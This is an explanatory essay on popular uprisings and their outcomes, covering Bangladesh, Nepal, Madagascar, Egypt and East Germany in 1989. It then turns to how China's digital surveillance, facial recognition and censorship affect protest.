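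The students proposed Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, who led an interim government that included some of them. The parties negotiated a reform programme, the July National Charter, which would limit a prime minister to ten years in office, protect the independence of the courts and the election commission, and create an upper house, according to Prokerala's *BNP distances itself from July National Charter-backed reform agenda* (2026). On 12 February 2026, nearly 69 percent of voters approved the reforms in a referendum. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won an overwhelming majority in a parliamentary election the same day. Its leader, Tarique Rahman, is the son of a former president and a former prime minister.

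The BNP then declined to carry out the reforms in the way voters had approved. Its MPs refused a second oath that would have made them members of a Constitutional Reform Council, and the party wants parliament to amend the constitution instead. Ali Riaz, who headed the reform commission, says in Prothom Alo's *Minor constitutional reforms will not change the structure of the state* (2026) that the BNP had earlier agreed that parliament needed additional powers for the task. A constitutional lawyer quoted in bdnews24.com's *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh’s Constitution* (2026) considers the dispute largely technical, since both sides support several of the main changes. One of these is a neutral caretaker government to run elections, which would make it easier to vote the BNP out.

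The student leaders founded the National Citizen Party, which is now a junior member of the opposition alliance. Bangladesh Chronicle's *BNP betrayed the July uprising and referendum verdict* reports that the party's convener, Nahid Islam, is the opposition's chief whip and accuses the government of betraying the uprising. He can say this in public and campaign against the government, which was dangerous under Hasina. Bangladeshi voters have therefore gained some power, though the students have little. The gain is incomplete because the Awami League could not compete in the election and nobody yet knows whether the BNP would accept defeat.

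### Nepal: a new prime minister within seven months

In September 2025, protests brought down Nepal's government in two days. Young Nepalis had been posting pictures of politicians' children with luxury goods, and that month the government blocked the main social media platforms. Protesters moved to Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and used a server called "Youth Against Corruption" to plan a march. About 30,000 people came on 8 September, roughly 0.1 percent of the population and far more than the police expected. According to a BBC investigation summarised by the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, ten minutes after a curfew began, officers were told over the police radio that they needed no further permission and should use the necessary force. Police killed 19 people that day.

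The next day, crowds burned the parliament building and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. The two days of unrest killed 76 people, according to The Straits Times' *Nepalis mark a year since deadly protests that toppled government* (2026). The army did not try to save Oli. It took control of the streets after he had resigned, and The Kathmandu Post's *Inside the five days when Army headquarters became Nepal’s political centre* (2026) describes how it became central to the talks on a new government. Activists on Discord had meanwhile chosen a candidate, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, who took office on 12 September. Their choice influenced the outcome, but her appointment still needed the consent of the president and the generals.

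Karki held an election on 5 March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, which was less than four years old, won 182 of the 275 seats. Its candidate Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister. More than nine-tenths of the members of parliament are new, according to Hindustan Times' *Nepal’s ex-rapper prime minister asks India for cash*. The police detained Oli and his former home minister the day after Shah took office, and the authorities have begun seizing assets from politicians' associates.

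Nepal was already a democracy, but for two decades the same few leaders had taken turns in coalition governments, and voters could hardly get rid of them. After the uprising, voters removed them. Of the three countries, Nepal comes closest to a transfer of power to the protesters' generation, though Shah was a politician before the protests and did not lead them. Some protesters feel forgotten. The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal’s politics* (2026) includes an interview with a 25-year-old man whom the police shot on the first day and who was still in hospital a year later. Injured protesters say the government has not delivered the medical care and jobs it promised.

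### Madagascar and Egypt: when the army joins the crowd

Young people in Madagascar used social media to organise protests on 25 September 2025 against water and power cuts, and soon demanded that President Andry Rajoelina resign. On 11 October Colonel Michael Randrianirina, who commanded the army unit CAPSAT, released a video urging soldiers and police to refuse to shoot their friends, brothers and sisters for pay. His men drove to the capital's main square in two armoured vehicles and opened it to the crowd. Rajoelina left the country the next day on a French military aircraft. allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025 divise encore* (2026) reports that at least 22 people died in the protests, and that the same unit had helped to put Rajoelina in power in 2009.

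Randrianirina became president on 17 October. The constitution required an election within 60 days, but he promised one within two years. By November 2026 the election commission had proposed October 2027, but the government still had no official timetable, according to allAfrica's *Le chef de l'État fait le point sur la concertation nationale* (2026). In April the cabinet included no representative of the protesters, and the police arrested several activists over new demonstrations about the same water and power cuts. Amnesty International counts at least 20 political detainees. Nciko writes for Amnesty in *Un an après le coup d'État militaire* that the government has also sought powers to carry out mass surveillance online.

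The movement had no leaders who could bargain with the colonel. One early participant told allAfrica that it split the day CAPSAT changed sides, because everyone claimed to be the real Gen Z. He now regrets not seeking a post in the new institutions. Iran's oil workers also lacked national leaders in 1979.

Egypt went through a longer version of this. The army declined to crush the crowds in Cairo in early 2011, and a council of generals took over when President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February. In June 2012, Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, a large Islamist organisation, as president. A year later, liberals and others who had marched with the Brotherhood against Mubarak joined enormous protests against Morsi, and the army arrested him on 3 July 2013. Security forces killed at least 817 people when they cleared a protest camp in Cairo that August, according to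 Human Rights Watch. General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who had led the coup, won the presidency in 2014 with 97 percent of the vote, according to official results.

Egypt's generals lost a president in 2011 but kept their weapons, businesses and chain of command. Military defection often allows a revolt to win, but it can also let the soldiers choose the next ruler. In Nepal and Bangladesh the army had the same opportunity and let civilians take office. Protesters in both countries had quickly agreed on a respected civilian who could govern, which may have helped, though three or four cases are too few to be sure.

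### How rare redistribution is

Fewer than 6 percent of successful violent revolutions led to democracy within five years, so it is fair to say that violent revolutions rarely redistribute political power. The same is not true of successful peaceful ones, more than half of which led to democracy, at least up to 2006. The odds are lower at the start of a peaceful campaign, when it may still fail. If 51 percent of peaceful campaigns win and 57 percent of the winners' countries are democracies five years later, about 29 percent of campaigns achieve both. At the success rate since 2010, the figure would be 19 percent or less, assuming that a victory is still as likely to lead to democracy. Some of these countries were also partly democratic before the revolt, so the true gain is smaller.

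No comparable dataset covers wealth, so claims about it must be weaker. Communist and other agrarian revolutions have often redistributed land on a huge scale, usually under governments that the recipients could not remove. Urban revolutions seem to change much less. Chenoweth and Cebul cite a study that found no association between youth participation in protests and youth unemployment in the following years.

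Revolts that permanently spread both power and wealth are the rarest. Portugal came close after April 1974, when junior officers overthrew a dictatorship and crowds filled the streets to support them. Farm labourers occupied about a million hectares of large estates in the south, and the country held free elections within a year. The democracy has lasted, but later governments returned most of the land to its former owners.

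## East Germany in 1989: how a closely watched population revolted anyway

Many of the peaceful victories in Chenoweth's data came in Eastern Europe around 1989, and East Germany's is probably the most surprising. The country's secret police had an informer for roughly every ninety people and knew most of the active dissidents. Yet the Berlin Wall opened less than ten weeks after 1,200 people gathered at a church in Leipzig. East Germany became the standard example for a family of theories about why revolts start so suddenly. These theories explain the speed quite well but leave out much of what made the revolt possible.

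### What the Stasi did

The Socialist Unity Party had ruled East Germany since the state was founded in 1949. In June 1953 about 500,000 people revolted against it, and Soviet tanks helped crush the uprising. The country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years, as Lohmann notes.

By 1989 the Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants. The Soviet KGB had about one for every 600. The Stasi also ran a network of unofficial informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts their number at around 1 percent of the population. Informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

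The early Stasi relied heavily on long prison sentences. From the 1970s, when the government wanted Western loans and recognition, the Stasi increasingly preferred methods that foreign journalists would not notice, which it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Officers might start a rumour that a pastor was having an affair, make sure a student failed her exams, or enter a man's flat while he was out and rearrange small objects until he doubted his sanity. They also spread hints that a member of a peace group was an informer, so that the group would fall apart. Many people who tried to leave the country still went to prison. Between 1963 and 1989 West Germany paid for the release of about 33,000 political prisoners.

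In June 1989 the Stasi told the party leadership that the country had about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, about 60 of whom it considered the hard core. It watched these people closely, but it could do little about the hundreds of thousands who belonged to no group and did not yet know that they would march.

### From 1,200 people to 300,000

A small congregation had prayed for peace at Leipzig's St Nicholas Church every Monday since the early 1980s, so anyone who wanted to protest already knew where to go and when. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* Stasi men tore the banners down in front of Western camera crews, who were in town for a trade fair. On 25 September at least 5,000 people marched in the first of thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations.

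Up to 20,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig on 2 October. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *20,000 demonstrators on the city ring* reports that police confronted them with helmets, shields, batons and dogs, and that the party's local newspaper called them hooligans. That Friday the newspaper printed a letter in which a militia commander promised to defend socialism by force of arms. On 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, police beat demonstrators in Berlin and other cities. People had good reason to take the threats seriously, because East Germany's parliament had endorsed the Chinese government's massacre around Tiananmen Square in June.

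The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen for the next Monday, 9 October, and hospitals prepared extra beds and blood. About 70,000 people came anyway. They walked around the ring road, chanting "no violence", and nobody fired.

The commanders had planned to break up a much smaller crowd. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, called Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership in Berlin, who said he would call back. Meanwhile, three of Hackenberg's colleagues had joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other local figures in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. With no order from Berlin, Hackenberg told his forces to hold back unless the crowd attacked them. By the time Krenz called back to approve, most of the march was over. Some militiamen had not reported for duty, and some who did could expect to see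 colleagues in the crowd. The evening fits Bellin's argument about large peaceful crowds.

Two dissidents had filmed the march from a church tower, and West German television showed the pictures the next day. On 16 October more than 100,000 people marched. The next morning the party's newspapers printed a few lines about it, the first neutral report of a demonstration. *Peaceful Revolution*, an article from the University of Potsdam, quotes the notice, which credited the restraint of both the security forces and the demonstrators. A week earlier the same newspapers had written about provocative mobs. Erich Honecker, who had led the party since 1971, resigned on 18 October. Between 200,000 and 300,000 people marched in Leipzig on each of the next two Mondays, and more than 300,000 on 6 November, in a city of just over half a million people.

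On 9 November a party spokesman announced, too early and by mistake, that East Germans could travel to the West immediately. Crowds went to the crossings in Berlin. The border guards had no instructions, and late that evening they opened the gates.

### How one person can stop a riot

Most of the marchers had obeyed the government all their lives, yet so many of them changed their behaviour within a month. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed that this can happen even if hardly anyone changes their mind.

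He imagined 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first man still breaks his window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so nobody joins him. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

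The general rule is simple. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is rioting at time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Small differences matter in more realistic crowds too. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stalls at about four people. If it is 13, practically everyone joins.

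A real crowd is probably less fragile than the one in the square, because people are less consistent. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with a little randomness in each decision, so that someone with a threshold of 2 sometimes joins after seeing one rioter. Such mistakes keep the riot growing past a gap in the thresholds, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The effect is stronger in larger groups, so one missing person is unlikely to decide whether a country revolts. Randomness can also start a revolt that has no natural leader. Without it, 100 furious people who each have a threshold of 1 would never riot, because each would be waiting for someone else to start.

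### Why nobody saw it coming

Early in 1990 the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans whether they had expected, a year earlier, a peaceful revolution. Only 5 percent said yes, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran (1989) had explained such surprises in *Sparks and prairie fires* before the Leipzig marches began, using France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979 as examples. Early in 1917, even Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like him would not live to see Russia's revolution. Kuran attributes these surprises to preference falsification, in which people hide their dislike of a regime and so mislead both the government and each other.

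In his model, each person weighs reputation (the rewards and punishments for being known as a supporter or an opponent) against integrity (the discomfort of saying what one does not believe). As an invented example, suppose pretending to support the government causes a teacher 30 points of discomfort. Open opposition would bring a penalty of 100 points if she were alone, but 2 points less for every 1 percent of the population that has already joined. Her threshold is therefore 35 percent, and she will join once more than that have. If another rigged election raises her discomfort to 40 points, her threshold falls to 30 percent, but she goes on teaching the official line and looks as loyal as before. If the same thing happens to many people, a trivial event can then bring them all out at once.

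Misery matters more in this account than in Tullock's calculation, because the discomfort of lying, like the value of defiance in El Salvador, does not depend on whether the revolt succeeds. Kuran also thinks new revolutionary governments turn on their own supporters so quickly because they have just seen how fast a government can lose everyone's support.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, puts more weight on what people know about the government. Each East German knew about his own polluted town or his daughter's rejected university application, but not whether his experience was typical. Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which came in five waves, and interprets them as a way for people to find out. Turnout is informative mainly when it differs from what people expected. A march of 20,000 is impressive if people expected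 5,000 but disappointing if they expected 50,000, so a movement can collapse soon after an enormous demonstration. It also matters who comes, because the usual dissidents would have marched anyway, while a crowd of shop assistants and engineers suggests that discontent is widespread.

### Whether the models predict anything

Granovetter did not test his model on real riots, and probably could not have, because nobody can observe a person's threshold until that person acts. Kuran's theory of preference falsification has a similar weakness. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that before an uprising, a nation of people hiding their opinions looks the same as a contented one. If so, the theory can explain any revolt after it happens but cannot predict one.

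That is slightly too harsh, because confidential surveys can reveal some of what people hide. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig found that the share of apprentices who identified strongly with the state fell from about half in 1985 to about a fifth in late 1988. The government kept such results secret. Anyone who had seen them could have concluded that the state was vulnerable, but not that it would fall in autumn 1989. Kuran would accept this, since he mainly predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people.

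Lohmann's account is easier to test, because it implies that protest should spread faster where news does. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden and in the far northeast could not. In a 2011 study, the political scientist Holger Kern compared the two groups and found no evidence that Western television made the protests of 1989 spread faster or further. This suggests that seeing pictures of a crowd was not what moved people to protest, but Lohmann's theory could still be right, since people could also hear about Leipzig from relatives or the radio.

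The turnout figures are also ambiguous. Crowds after 17 October may have grown because people knew that others were marching, or because they could read in the party's own newspapers that the police were holding back. The jump from 20,000 to 70,000 on 9 October is harder to attribute to police restraint, because the danger appeared to be increasing that week.

### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

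All three theories allow for safety in numbers, but Slee doubts that larger crowds are generally safer. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, because a government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one.

An experiment in Hong Kong supports his doubt. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the city's annual democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many of the other students surveyed they thought planned to go. In fact, 17 percent did. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two-thirds of the students. Two weeks after it, they asked everyone whether they had gone, and 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

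Students were less likely to march when they expected more people to join. Among those who had guessed too low and now expected a bigger turnout, 1.4 percent went, compared with 3.5 percent of similar students who had not received the figure. Those who had guessed too high now expected a smaller turnout, and 7.3 percent of them went, compared with 0.9 percent of similar students without the figure.

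These percentages imply that only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, and the 0.9 percent is one student out of 113. The result for those who had guessed too low is only weakly significant, although the pattern across the whole sample is unlikely to be chance. The students also reported their own attendance, but nearly half had told the researchers that they favoured independence for Hong Kong, so the students were probably willing to admit to a legal march.

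Cantoni and colleagues found hints of several motives. Some students may have felt that a march that was already big enough did not need them, as the collective-action problem predicts. The students also expected larger protests to be more likely both to succeed and to provoke a crackdown. Those who attended after learning that the march would be small had unusually radical friends, whom they may have wanted to impress.

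This does not show that East Germans felt the same way. Hong Kong's government tolerated small marches in 2016, and this one took place every year, so a student who stayed at home could go next time. Cantoni and colleagues expect the opposite pattern where all protest is illegal, as in Eastern Europe before 1989, because the police will attack a crowd of any size and a larger one spreads the risk. Kurzman's witnesses in Iran, who grew bolder as the movement grew, fit this pattern. Still, crowds do not always attract more people, and a government that allows some protest may be harder to overthrow than one that allows none.

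### Emigrants, Moscow and the pastors

A revolt by half a million people failed in 1953, but a crowd of 70,000 in one city began the collapse of the state in 1989. Soviet policy can explain much of this difference, while thresholds cannot explain it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had made clear by the summer of 1989 that he would not use force to save his allies. The more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers still in East Germany stayed in their barracks. Hackenberg and Krenz therefore had to decide whether to start a massacre when their own forces might not be able to suppress the revolt.

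In the models, the crowd is also a fixed group of people, but in 1989 many East Germans were leaving the country. About a fifth of the population had left by 1961, when the government built the Wall to stop people from leaving. From 1962 to 1988 only about 0.1 percent left each year, according to Lichter and colleagues. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, and about 340,000 people, or 2 percent of the population, left East Germany that year.

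The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that emigration weakens protest, because the people most likely to complain are the first to leave. In 1993 he concluded that in East Germany emigration and protest had reinforced each other. Bleiker (2024), in a study that first appeared in English in 1993, also examines emigration and open dissent together as causes of the collapse. The departures showed people how unhappy their neighbours were, and Runde Ecke Leipzig links them directly to the growth of the marches. They also acted like a strike, since hospitals lost doctors and factories lost young skilled workers, but unlike strikers these people were not coming back. The government could stop the departures only by closing the borders, which it did on 3 October, and that made those who remained angrier. An elite that relied on machines instead of these workers might welcome their departure.

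Those who stayed still had to organise, and the Protestant Church was the only large organisation that the party did not control. In *Networks of Dissent*, Buggle, Deter and Lange used records of where more than 1,600 pastors had studied and worked to map personal ties between cities, then compared the map with weekly records of protest in 645 cities. If a pastor in one city had ties to a second city where people were protesting, the chance of a protest in the first city the following week rose by up to 4.9 percentage points. The Potsdam article describes this as an increase of more than 60 percent, which implies a rise from roughly 8 percent to 13 percent. Ties to Leipzig had a stronger effect.

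To rule out the possibility that rebellious pastors had moved to rebellious cities, Buggle and colleagues looked only at ties from the pastors' first jobs, which the church authorities usually assigned. They estimate that without the network there would have been 380 protests during the ten weeks of the revolution instead of 566. The difference is large, but by this estimate about two-thirds of the protests would have happened anyway.

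The network mattered most in cities far from Leipzig, where news arrived more slowly, and in places with bad pollution or housing. Together with Kern's result on television, this suggests that people needed to hear about the protests from someone they trusted, who could also tell them what to do next. The Stasi also had informers inside the Church, but knowing about a pastor's friendships did not end them. Threshold models in which everyone watches the same crowd leave out the role of these personal ties.

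### What the informers left behind

The Stasi disappeared within months. Citizens began occupying its offices in early December 1989 to stop officers from destroying the files. Since 1992, people have been able to read what informers wrote about them.

Lichter and colleagues looked for lasting effects of the spying by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. The Stasi office in each of East Germany's fifteen districts decided how intensively to recruit informers, while the central government decided nearly everything else, so these counties could have similar people and policies but different numbers of informers. Simply comparing heavily watched places with others would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already difficult. The border comparison works as long as nothing else important changed at the border. The districts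 ceased to exist in 1990, so later district policies could not affect it.

After reunification, people from the more heavily watched side trusted strangers less, were less interested in politics, and were less inclined to vote. Where informer density was one standard deviation higher (a little over a third of the average), people earned 84 euros a month less, spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed, and fewer of them started businesses. The effect on trust was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

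Some of the distrust may come from people reading their files after the state fell, when they could discover that a friend or a husband had informed on them. Either way, the damage outlasted the state, and it weakened the kind of trust that the pastors' network depended on. Computer surveillance needs far fewer informers, so it may damage that trust less.

### Who took the leading posts

The people who started the revolt did badly in the first free election, on 18 March 1990. Alliance 90, which included several of the main civil rights groups, won 2.9 percent of the vote. A conservative alliance that promised rapid reunification won 48 percent. The new prime minister, Lothar de Maizière, gave ministries to several pastors, including Rainer Eppelmann and Markus Meckel. Two East Germans later held the highest offices in united Germany. Angela Merkel, a pastor's daughter, became chancellor,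 and Joachim Gauck, a pastor from Rostock, became president.

In *Wer beherrscht den Osten?* (2016), Michael Bluhm and Olaf Jacobs of Leipzig University found that people from East Germany made up 87 percent of the population in the eastern states but held only 23 percent of the leading posts there. They held about 70 percent of the posts in state governments but made up only about 13 percent of senior judges. Few East Germans had trained in West German law, and many officials lost their posts because of their record with the party or the Stasi. The agency that privatised state industry sold roughly 85 percent of it to West Germans and about 5 percent to East Germans, who had little capital to bid with.

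The revolution therefore gave East Germans a new elite, mostly from outside the East. It also gave them the power to remove their rulers, which they had not had since before Hitler. That power is greatest in their own states, since they are only about a fifth of voters nationwide. In 2014 the Left Party, whose roots go back to the old ruling party, took over the government of the eastern state of Thuringia under Bodo Ramelow, a trade unionist from the West. Ten years later it lost an election and left office.

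## Digital surveillance and censorship in China: whether computers can prevent a revolt from forming

China's police have tools that East Germany's Stasi lacked. They can pick out a face in a crowd and get an alert when someone on a watch list buys a train ticket, while censors can stop a message before anyone reads it. The evidence suggests that these tools reduce protest and help the police find activists, but they did not prevent protests in many Chinese cities in November 2022. It is much less certain that the government can use them to learn what people think.

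Computers could help to prevent a revolt in four ways:

- The police can find organisers early, before there is a crowd.
- Each participant faces a higher risk of punishment.
- Discontent stays private and never becomes common knowledge.
- Rulers learn what people really think, so they can respond in time.

The higher risk of punishment weakens safety in numbers. A huge crowd protects marchers only if the police have to catch them during the march. If cameras have recorded every face, the police can keep making arrests for months.

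In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a problem he called the dictator's dilemma. A dictator stays in power by frightening opponents and buying loyalty. But frightened people praise him whatever they think, so the more he represses them, the less he knows about his real support. He cannot tell whether to spend more on police or on pensions, and he may overpay his supporters to be safe. A ruler who could see what people thought without asking them would escape the dilemma.

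### Arresting a few people instead of paying everyone

Such a ruler would not necessarily treat people better. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that the ruler would arrest more people and spend less on the rest. Suppose a county has 100 people who would organise a protest and 10,000 who would join one. If the police cannot identify the 100, the government's best option is to build clinics and pay benefits so that the 10,000 have less reason to join. If the police can identify them, arresting them is cheaper.

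Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police computer system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who travels to complain about local officials) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

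Forty prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Over the next two years, their counties spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than Xu would otherwise have expected. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall in social spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so moving money to security could explain only part of it.

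To study the cameras, Xu used a database of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. The 660 or so counties that piloted the cameras each detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties. The average was only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. This is about one more recorded prisoner per county every ten years, although many detentions probably go unrecorded and a county may have only a few organisers.

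The evidence on cameras is stronger than the evidence on spending. Xu identified the forty prefectures from ministry awards for excellent work, and a keen police force might have spent more anyway. The ministry spread the camera pilots across all provinces, and past arrests did not predict which counties it chose. By 2017, however, pilot counties were detaining no more activists than other counties. The police may have already jailed most of the activists, or people may have learned to hide.

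Digital surveillance also seems to provoke less resentment than informers do. In a talk that Rutgers (2022) advertised, Xu reported that both deter people from taking part in politics, but that digital surveillance can expand without much resistance because it intrudes less on daily life.

### Facial recognition and the weather

Arrests show that the police are active, but not that there is less protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured protest more directly in *AI-tocracy*, using 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020. They also collected nearly three million government purchasing contracts, about 28,000 of them between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

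Comparing places with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, because the police buy it where there has been unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Beraja and colleagues therefore used thunder, rain and wind, which affect whether people go out to protest and which the police do not control. If the technology works, good protest weather should lead to less unrest where the police already have a lot of facial recognition than where they have little.

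Beraja and colleagues found that one standard deviation more police facial recognition cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by a quarter. They say the effect fell by half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, though their estimates imply about 60 percent. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition that hospitals, schools and banks had bought.

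Although the weather was random, police forces did not buy this technology at random, so those that bought more of it may also have differed in other ways. The main estimate is only weakly significant in some versions of the analysis. The unrest data come from news reports, and only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

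Reducing unrest by a quarter would still leave most of it. But many people wait for others to go first, so a slightly smaller crowd at the start could keep a protest from growing. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. A government that needs fewer officers on the street relies less on people who might refuse its orders.

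### What the censors delete

The Iranian government cut off almost everyone's internet in January 2026, but China's censors usually remove posts on particular topics instead. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) identified those topics by downloading millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors reached them, then checking which had disappeared.

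Posts that harshly criticised the state and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than others, but posts about events that might bring people together were. According to a summary by Lantern, an organisation that works on internet access, about 80 percent of posts about such events disappeared, whether they attacked or supported the government, compared with about 10 percent of posts on other topics. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei, whose arrest in April 2011 set off a surge of posts and a sharp rise in deletions.

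This pattern makes sense for a government worried about common knowledge. Beijing can learn about a local problem from a complaint about a corrupt mayor, but other people can use a post about a crowd outside the mayor's office to find and join it. Leaving the complaint online also helps the government with the dictator's dilemma.

Researchers disagree about how much criticism the censors tolerate. *Dilemma of Criticism* describes a rival view that the party bans whatever threatens its legitimacy. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, argue that the censors were most tolerant when the government had invited public comment. The posts studied are also old. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping, China's leader, discussing organ transplants and living to 150 with Vladimir Putin. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes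 a WeChat user whose joke about the conversation never reached the colleague he or she sent it to. The joke was unlikely to start a protest, so censors now seem to block at least some mockery of Xi simply because it mocks him.

The government also fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. They based the estimate on leaked emails from one district's propaganda office, so the national figure is rough. The fake comments rarely argue with critics and mostly change the subject, often when people might protest (Harvard Gazette, *Behind China's viral curtain*).

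Roberts, one of the three, later distinguished three kinds of censorship. One frightens people, one makes information tedious to find, and one buries it under other material. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) notes that the last two are less likely to cause a backlash, because people may not notice them.

### Students who could read anything

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much people want censored information by offering students at two Beijing universities free access to the uncensored internet for eighteen months. About 1,800 students took part in the study. Nearly half of those offered access never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

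Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news by rewarding them for finding quiz answers there. These students kept reading it after the quizzes ended. They learned about events that Chinese media do not report, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. They told their roommates some of what they had learned, but too little for it to spread far.

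Censorship therefore seems to work partly because most people do not look for what is missing. It might work less well in a crisis, when people have a reason to look. The experiment studied students at elite universities in fairly calm years, and it measured their opinions and plans rather than whether they protested.

### November 2022

Such a crisis came in the third year of China's covid restrictions. In late November 2022, workers at the Foxconn factory in Zhengzhou, which makes a large share of the world's iPhones, fought with police over pay and living conditions. On 24 November, a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents. Within days, people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities and on many university campuses. They held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to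 resign.

The censors had not stopped this discontent from becoming common knowledge. People in most cities had lived through lockdowns and could hear their neighbours complaining, so they knew without social media that others were angry. No organisation planned the protests, so the police had few leaders to arrest beforehand. The blank pages that protesters held up also gave the censors no words to search for.

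Surveillance was more useful afterwards. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that the police filled the streets, the protests soon stopped, and the authorities detained or pressured some participants. These crowds were far smaller than Leipzig's, and the police never had to decide whether to shoot at a crowd too big to arrest. The protests are therefore weak evidence of whether China's security forces would stay loyal in a revolt.

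On 7 December the government dropped most of its covid restrictions. The protests probably hastened this, but they were not the only cause. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading despite the lockdowns, and the restrictions were damaging the economy. People won a large change in their daily lives but no more power over the government, which suppressed public discussion of the protests.

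Smaller protests are common. Freedom House, an American organisation, counted 937 in its China Dissent Monitor for the third quarter of 2024, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Most were by workers or homeowners, typically over unpaid wages or unfinished apartments that developers had already sold. These protesters usually want money from a particular company and appeal to the government for help. Their protests show that surveillance has not made people too afraid to gather, but that does not mean it is failing, since its main political purpose is to stop separate local disputes from joining into a national movement. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest even helps Beijing, because it reveals what local officials hide.

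### What the rulers still do not know

Local officials have reason to hide problems, since their careers depend on the figures they report. In *Juking the Stats*, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared Chinese provinces' reported economic growth with growth in their electricity use, which gets less attention from superiors. Reported economic growth exceeded growth in electricity use by a wider margin in years when a province changed leaders, as one would expect if officials exaggerated when it mattered most for their careers.

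Computers do not remove this incentive. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and people with a red code could not travel. In June 2022, officials in Henan province turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red, although they posed no health risk. Many had lost access to their savings in a banking scandal and were planning to protest. The app stopped them efficiently, but it gave false information to anyone who relied on it to track the virus, and it showed the public that officials used the codes for more than health.

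Censorship can also damage the data that a government's AI learns from. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the authoritarian data problem. Software learns to recognise dangerous posts from examples, and it has few examples if people are too frightened to write such posts. It may then miss dangerous posts in a crisis, when people suddenly speak freely. An earlier summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) used the term "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

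Yang tested the idea with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that training on more posts from China barely helped, because people had censored those too. Training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped considerably. Yang found that the model became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises.

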